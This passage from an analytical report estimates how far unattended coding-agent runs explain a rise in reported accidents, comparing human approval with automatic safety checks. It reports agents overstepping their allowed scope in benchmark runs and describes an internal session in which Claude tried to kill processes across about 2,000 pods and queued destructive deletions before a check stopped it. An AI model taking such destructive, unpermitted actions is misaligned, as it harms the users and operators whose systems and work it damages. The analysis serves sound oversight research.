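Counting refusals also misses what a person can prevent by answering an agent's questions. The benchmark by Qu and colleagues suggests that this could matter a lot. Three products that tend to carry on without asking overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which tends to ask. When both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped about 25 times as often as OpenHands.

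If the whole gap came from asking, and a person always gave the right answer, R would be about 25 and reports would rise by 83%. These figures are probably far too high, because the products differ in other ways. A user can also answer some questions in advance. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage.

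The simulated user in Wang and colleagues' experiment let no harm through. With a reviewer that good as the baseline, R would be infinite and reports would exactly double.

An automatic check can push R below 1. The check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which gives an R of about 0.13 compared with the testers. At that R, doubling the unattended share from 20% to 40% would cut reports by 21%.

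The check looks much less protective in an independent test. In *Shall We Approve?*, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of one set of tasks with Claude Code's automatic check and in 19.7% with no approval. If people would still have refused 13.6% of the harmful commands, R is about 0.87 and reports fall by only 3%. The agent and reviewer were both models from other companies, and the agent ran outside Claude Code when there was no approval, so this test isn't a clean measure of the product either.

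Some unattended runs now use bypass mode and others use the check. If all of them used bypass mode at first and half use the check now, their average R falls from 1.16 to about 0.64, using Anthropic's figures. Reports would then fall by 17% even though the unattended share had doubled.

### Relative risk from the permission settings in reports

We can also estimate R without an experiment, by comparing how common automatic approval is among reported failures and among ordinary sessions. If it appears more often in failures, it may be risky. When c is its share of reports and s its share of sessions,

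R = [c ÷ (1 − c)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]

Zhong and colleagues labelled 80 of their 290 reports, or 28%, as involving automatic approval. The share of all sessions that use automatic approval could plausibly be 20% (based on Anthropic's new users), 40% (based on its experienced users) or 25% (based on the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode). The last column assumes that a third of the other 210 reports also involved automatic approval but didn't mention it.

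| Share of sessions with automatic approval | R from the 80 labelled reports | R if a third of the others also had it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The calculation rests on several doubtful assumptions:

- **Automatic approval means absence.** Some users turn off prompts and keep watching. If people walk away from half of these sessions, and watching protects as well as approving, an R of 1.5 for automatic approval means an R of 2 for absence.
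- **The reports mention the permission setting.** Many victims leave it out, which makes R too low.
- **The products match.** The session figures are for Claude Code, which accounts for only 97 of the 290 reports. Suppose two products have equal use and equal loss rates, and automatic approval has no effect on either. If 20% of sessions use it in one product and 60% in the other, it will appear in 40% of all losses. Comparing that with the first product's 20% gives an R of 2.7, when the true value is 1.
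- **Both shares count the same thing.** The label on the reports includes users who once clicked "allow always", but the 25% counts only bypass mode. If half of all sessions had some form of automatic approval, R would be about 0.4.
- **The reports represent real losses.** Only 158 of them are confirmed incidents, and the share of those with automatic approval could be anywhere from 4% to 51%. Across the three session figures, R could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 4.1.
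- **The users are otherwise alike.** Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Sessions with and without automatic approval may therefore come from rather different people, with different backups and different habits.

The errors can push R in either direction, so the 1.5 deserves little confidence. The method is more useful for testing large values of R. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, an R of 10 would mean that about 71% of the reports should involve it. For R to be that high, Zhong and colleagues must have missed automatic approval in about 60% of the reports they didn't label as involving it. That is possible, because victims say little about their settings, but it is a lot to assume.

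### Longer runs and more runs

If unattended runs contain ten times as many commands as attended ones, an R of 1.16 per command becomes about 11.6 per run. Reports then increase by 68% when the unattended share of runs rises from 20% to 40%.

Almost all of that increase comes from agents running more commands. If attended runs have 50 commands and unattended ones have 500, the average run grows by 64%, from 140 commands to 230. The loss of supervision adds only about another 2%.

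The ceiling assumes that R stays constant, so growth in run length could also push the rise in reports above it. If unattended runs went from 10 to 20 times the length of attended ones while their share doubled, reports would rise about 3.2-fold. Claude Code's interactive sessions show little sign of such a change, since only the very longest turns became much longer, but those figures don't include scripted runs.

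Unattended operation can also increase N, because people may start sessions they wouldn't have started if they had to watch them. An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, including unattended jobs that compile his daily notes, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. We don't know how many he would have started if he had to watch each one, but he probably wouldn't have used Claude Code for the daily notes.

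Suppose people can start three times as many runs per hour when they don't have to watch, and the unattended share of their working time rises from 20% to 40%. An unattended hour then has three times the runs and 1.16 times the risk per run, so it produces about 3.5 times the losses of an attended hour. Setting R to 3.5 gives a 33% rise in reports. The ceiling is still a doubling, because the unattended share doubles while total working time stays the same.

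That limit doesn't apply when runs need almost no human time, as with scheduled jobs, or when unattended operation attracts people who would otherwise not use agents. If such runs doubled N, unattended operation would have doubled reports through volume alone. This is the most plausible way unattended operation could explain a large part of the rise.

### Rare catastrophes

A person who is present might prevent few ordinary losses but most catastrophes, perhaps because they can stop a long deletion before it finishes. The overall R is the average of the R values for each kind of loss, weighted by how common that kind is when someone is present. If one in ten attended losses is catastrophic, with an R of 50, and the rest have an R of 1.16, the average is about 6. Reports then rise by 50% when the unattended share goes from 20% to 40%.

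Catastrophes may also make up most of the reports, since small losses rarely attract attention. In that case the right value of R could be close to 50, and reports would rise by just over 90%. The ceiling applies to catastrophes too.

There is little evidence on whether R is that high for large losses. Among Anthropic's flagged sessions, those with manual approval had a higher rate of serious harm at every severity level than those with an automatic check. We'd expect the opposite if human approval were especially good at preventing disasters, but the automatic check can stop disasters too. In a long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The check caught the commands before they ran.

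### Publicity and a lower starting share

If unattended losses are more likely to become public than attended ones, the effect on reports is the same as that of a higher R. If they are twice as likely to become public, an R of 1.16 acts like 2.3, and raising the unattended share from 20% to 40% increases reports by 21%. If they are half as likely, the same R acts like 0.58, and reports fall by 9%. The ceiling is the same in both cases.

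Unattended operation could account for more of the rise if its starting share was below 20%. The 20% figure is the rate of automatic approval among people who signed up after September 2025, and some of them were surely watching their agents. The unattended share across 2025 could have been 5%. An increase from 5% to 40% would allow up to an eightfold rise in reports, enough to account for the whole increase.

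| R | Where the value comes from | Unattended share 20% to 40% | Unattended share 5% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Automatic check in Anthropic's experiment | 0.79 times | 0.68 times |
| 0.87 | Automatic check in the independent test | 0.97 times | 0.95 times |
| 1.16 | Anthropic's testers | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
| 2.5 | Participants in the simulated day | 1.23 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | Illustrative | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
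| 25 | Largest gap between products with the same model | 1.8 times | 4.8 times |
| No limit | Perfect reviewer | 2 times | 8 times |

The lower starting share makes little difference unless R is large. An increase in the unattended share from 5% to 40% would need an R of about 120 to produce a sevenfold rise by itself. With a final share of 40%, no value of R is enough unless the starting share was below 6%. Even if every run were unattended today, a sevenfold rise would require a starting share below about 14%.

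An R of 10 with a start of 5% gives a threefold rise, which would make unattended operation one of the main causes. Both numbers are possible, but they would have to be true at the same time, and the second estimate reaches an R of 10 only if most victims who used automatic approval didn't say so.

### What usage and publicity have to supply

Use of coding agents grew roughly 5- to 12-fold between the two periods used for the accident counts. The table shows how much of the 7.1-fold rise in accidents is left after accounting for unattended operation, and then for growth in use. The last two columns give the factor by which the product of r and p must have changed to explain what is left. A value below 1 means that the product must have fallen.

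| Effect of more unattended runs | Left to explain | Left if use grew 5-fold | Left if use grew 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 times (R = 1.16) | 6.9 times | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| 1.23 times (R = 2.5) | 5.8 times | 1.2 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.64 times (R = 10) | 4.3 times | 0.9 times | 0.4 times |
| 2 times (ceiling from 20% to 40%) | 3.6 times | 0.7 times | 0.3 times |

Growth in use can therefore account for most or all of the rise. At the low end, with R at 1.16, publicity would have to grow by about 40%, which is easy to believe after a year of news stories about deleted databases. At the high end, reported accidents rose more slowly than use, so either runs became safer or a smaller share of losses became public.

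Some measures of use grew much less. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity has somewhat more than doubled since late 2025. If N had also just doubled and R were 1.16, publicity and the attended loss rate would together have to account for a factor of about 3.4. But this measure counts a project once whether an agent worked on it for an afternoon or every night for a year, so it almost certainly understates the growth in runs.

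The sevenfold rise is uncertain, because chance alone allows true growth of anywhere from 4-fold to 13-fold. With R at 1.16, the factor left for publicity and the attended loss rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5. In that range, a 3% effect from unattended operation would be impossible to detect, and even a 64% effect would be hard to detect. If company evaluations inflated the count as much as they could have, real accidents rose only 4.5-fold, which fivefold growth in use would more than explain.

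Better models may have lowered r. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of their rebuilt incidents, and it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models in their main test. Older or weaker models also repeated 23 of the reported mistakes that none of those five made. If r fell by a third and use grew fivefold, publicity would need to have roughly doubled to produce the sevenfold rise.

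However, all these runs took place in environments built to contain a hazard. If companies have given agents more passwords and more access to live systems since 2025, agents encounter such hazards more often in ordinary runs, and r could have risen even as the models improved. The catalogue counts can't separate that change from a rise in publicity, because r and p appear in the formula only as a product.
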